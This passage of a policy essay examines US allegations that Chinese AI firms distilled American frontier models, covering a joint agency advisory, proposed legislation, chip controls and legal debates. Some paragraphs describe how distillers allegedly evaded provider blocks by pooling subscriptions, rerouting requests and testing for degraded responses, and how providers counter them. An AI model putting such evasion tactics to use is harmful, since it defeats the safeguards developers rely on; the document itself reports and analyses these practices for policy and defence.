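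In the summer Kratsios made the narrower accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own models and had a sophisticated system for evading restrictions, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. Given the release dates, both claims could be partly right. Fable 5 became generally available on June 9, according to Anthropic's announcement, and Moonshot released K3 five weeks later, on July 16. That is probably enough time to fine-tune a nearly finished model on new data, but not to build one.

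### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed case against distillation by Chinese companies on September 8, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) goes through the allegations company by company.

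| Company | Some of the teacher models | What the agencies say it was for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) and K3 (from Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's customer service and agent work |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, several versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4's coding and agent work |
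| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing chain-of-thought reasoning |

The agencies also say the companies kept costs down and avoided detection by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers, and using software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The companies allegedly tested the quality of the responses they received as well, to find out whether a provider was tampering with them. The agencies advise giving suspected distillers worse responses, but a distiller who tests for tampering may notice.

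Some of the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted can't have helped to train the original V3 or R1, because they came out later. SecureWorld's list of targeted models includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of them. The agencies may mean the updates that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but then the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek caught up in the first place.

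The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The data also might not have cost much. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of $5.6 million. The agencies' point is much stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent on developing the teacher models.

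SecureWorld also cautions against reading too much into the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns, which would go beyond being aware of them.

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry also commented, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国AI企業による米国AIモデル「蒸留」に関する米側のサイバーセキュリティ勧告に商務部がコメント* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

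Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry addressed none of the specific claims, such as which company used which model or how it routed its requests. This omission is fairly weak evidence of guilt. A company that had distilled Claude would have good reason to keep quiet, but an innocent company might also say little because it would find its innocence hard to prove.

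### A law to identify and sanction distillers

The main bill of the kind OpenAI supports is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. According to CNAS, it would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign entities that extract model capabilities without authorization. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22. 林 wrote in July that the full House had passed it, but may have confused this with the committee vote. The bill was not yet law on November 15, when Hansen (2026) urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. OpenAI was still asking for such a law on November 20, so the bill appears not to have become law as of early December.

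The government could already do quite a lot under existing law. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and American companies need a license to sell them controlled technology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that listing a company would also warn cloud providers and chip distributors that dealing with it is risky. IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials threatened sanctions in July. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, so something other than a lack of legal power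 may be holding it back.

The government would first have to establish who was responsible, whichever law it used. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, and it published no technical evidence. That may be enough to close accounts, but sanctions against a whole company should require more, such as evidence that managers ordered the work or that the company trained on the results. Intelligence agencies may have such evidence, and the "identify" part of the bill could be the most useful.

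A second, more modest bill would direct the standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides sponsored the bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

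Harrigan gave Johnson an economic argument for the bill. He thinks China may prefer to stay 6 to 12 months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost. If the American market then faltered, China could spend the money it had saved on overtaking the United States. Whitesides instead argued that each month of delay gives American companies more time to build safeguards, which is closer to OpenAI's argument.

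OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put less weight on legislation when he spoke to reporters in July. Semafor reports that he said it was reasonable for the public to care about the issue, but that solving it was ultimately "a technical question".

### Chip export controls

A distiller can collect a rival's outputs with hardly any computing power, but it then needs chips to fine-tune the student model, improve it with reinforcement learning, and run it for customers. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that reinforcement learning is a large part of what makes a distilled model good. A company with plenty of traces but few chips would therefore struggle to make full use of the traces.

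But chip controls could also make distillation more attractive. If a company lacks the chips to develop a method through trial-and-error training, it will want to copy the method from a model that already uses it. Stronger controls would then reduce what a distiller can do with each trace while giving it more reason to collect traces. This suggests that OpenAI shouldn't expect controls to reduce the number of attacks, though it isn't an argument against them.

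Anthropic made the same request in July. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company urged tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from the controls even if distillation stopped, since their rivals would have fewer chips.

The White House's policy on chips conflicts with OpenAI's request. Urwin writes that President Trump has kept up the trade in AI chips with China despite objections within his own party. By April, three senators had introduced a bipartisan bill that would contradict this policy by strengthening export controls. The administration could accept OpenAI's request for sanctions on distillers and still reject its request on chips.

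### What OpenAI advises other developers to do

Other developers can follow OpenAI's advice without legislation. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI recommends that they check both answers and tool calls for leaked reasoning, record successful attacks and retry them after every update to the defenses, and agree on enforcement standards with their partners.

Old attacks are worth retrying because improving a defense in one way can weaken it in another. Suppose a developer retrains its input classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, and 12 of its 500 recorded attacks now succeed again. By rerunning the recorded attacks, the developer can find this out in an afternoon, rather than when a distiller uses one of them. Recorded attacks would help less against new methods, so developers also need attackers that adapt, like the six models OpenAI used in its own test.

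The advice about partners is harder to follow because it depends on their cooperation. A cloud provider earns money from customers the model's developer might want to ban, and it may not want to share those customers' payment details. A common standard would at least settle in advance what evidence is enough to close an account on both services.

The agencies want wider information sharing that includes model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. SecureWorld objects that the agencies don't specify who should convene this group or what legal protection the companies would have. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exchanging information on distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

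The agencies advise providers to secretly give suspected distillers worse responses, but SecureWorld reports that they also say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. A provider can only do this if it knows which suspicious customers are researchers.

### Is distillation theft?

LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, objects to the word "theft" in the title of H.R. 8283 because a distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or download the model's weights or code. In LawAI's view, copyright doesn't cover distillation either, since the distiller doesn't copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as the code. LawAI also opposes extending copyright to create a property right in a model's outputs. Toner similarly told the Senate that the American companies had alleged a breach of contract.

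OpenAI can close an account for breaking its terms, but to get compensation it would normally have to sue, and suing someone in another country who used a false name is rarely worth the trouble. 林 describes similar difficulties with other American laws. Prosecutors can't easily use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against suspects abroad, and in a trade-secret case OpenAI would have to show that the outputs its rival collected led to the rival's capabilities.

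IAPS's proposal to use the 2022 act depends on calling distillation theft of trade secrets. American law generally protects a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. OpenAI sells its models' ordinary answers to anyone with an account, so it could hardly call them secret. Protected reasoning is a much better candidate because OpenAI withholds it, encrypts it and forbids customers to extract it. A company that extracted this reasoning could therefore be in a different legal position from one that trained on ordinary answers, even though both broke OpenAI's rules.

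H.R. 8283 would avoid much of this problem. Despite the bill's title, the passage that CNAS quotes concerns the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities", which wouldn't require proof that an output was property. Congress can punish something that isn't theft, so LawAI's objection is stronger against the rhetoric and the use of existing laws than against a new law.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

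The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, agrees that industrial-scale extraction calls for a legal response. But it warns that a badly designed law could criminalize ordinary academic benchmarking and stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones continue unpunished. Benchmarking looks rather like distillation because a researcher sends a model thousands of hard problems and saves the answers.

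This concern applies more to OpenAI's own rules than to the two bills. The bills target foreign entities, so American start-ups would have little to fear from them. OpenAI's ban on building substitutes applies to everyone, and American groups that build open models, such as Ai2, are more likely to obey it than distillers with thousands of fake accounts. If enforcement is imperfect, the ban could mainly hold back honest competitors.

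OpenAI's best reply is probably that developing a frontier model is very expensive, and no company has to help its rivals undercut it. Harrigan makes the same point when he says that distillation rewards copying over innovation. Competitors can also still train on open models or pay people to write examples. But as customers rely more on a few companies' models for all kinds of work, a ban on one use of those models becomes more restrictive. The safety argument doesn't justify a ban this broad, since it gives no reason to stop a careful American lab from building a model with equally good safeguards.

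### The companies' own training data

Another objection is that OpenAI is complaining about something it did itself. CyberScoop reports the agencies' accusations alongside the lawsuits that artists, authors and media organizations have brought against American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment.

A distiller has agreed to terms that forbid distillation, and often lies about who it is, whereas AI companies collected much of their training text from public web pages. The companies also argue in court that training on such text is fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. But authors have a better case than OpenAI in one respect, because they hold copyright in their books and articles. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so OpenAI may own nothing comparable in its models' outputs. Unless it relied on the contract,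 OpenAI would find it hard to argue both that it may learn from a novel without asking and that nobody may learn from its model's answers.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt claims that distillation wrongs OpenAI, but it is a weaker objection to the argument that copied models lose their safeguards. If a copied model would help someone attack a hospital's computers, it would be just as dangerous regardless of how OpenAI had treated novelists.

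### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The case for sanctions and export controls also depends on how much the Chinese companies gain from distillation, and the two governments disagree about this. The American agencies regard distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, while China's foreign ministry attributes the companies' progress to self-reliance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that China can "never get ahead" because it distills American models. That doesn't follow, because some student models have surpassed their teachers, as Hartman and colleagues note, and a company can combine distillation with its own research.

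Even OpenAI's Dean Ball doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, so opinion doesn't divide neatly by country either. The agencies' figures don't settle the question because they measure how much the companies took, not how much it improved their models. The figures run to billions of tokens, but Javaheri and colleagues' experiments showed that the benefit depends heavily on the base model.

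Anthropic's and OpenAI's new defenses may provide some evidence of how much the six Chinese companies depend on distillation. If it is the core of their strategy, and the defenses work about as well as reported, their next models should improve more slowly. If the models improve as fast as before, either distillation mattered less than the agencies believe or the companies have found another way to get what they need.
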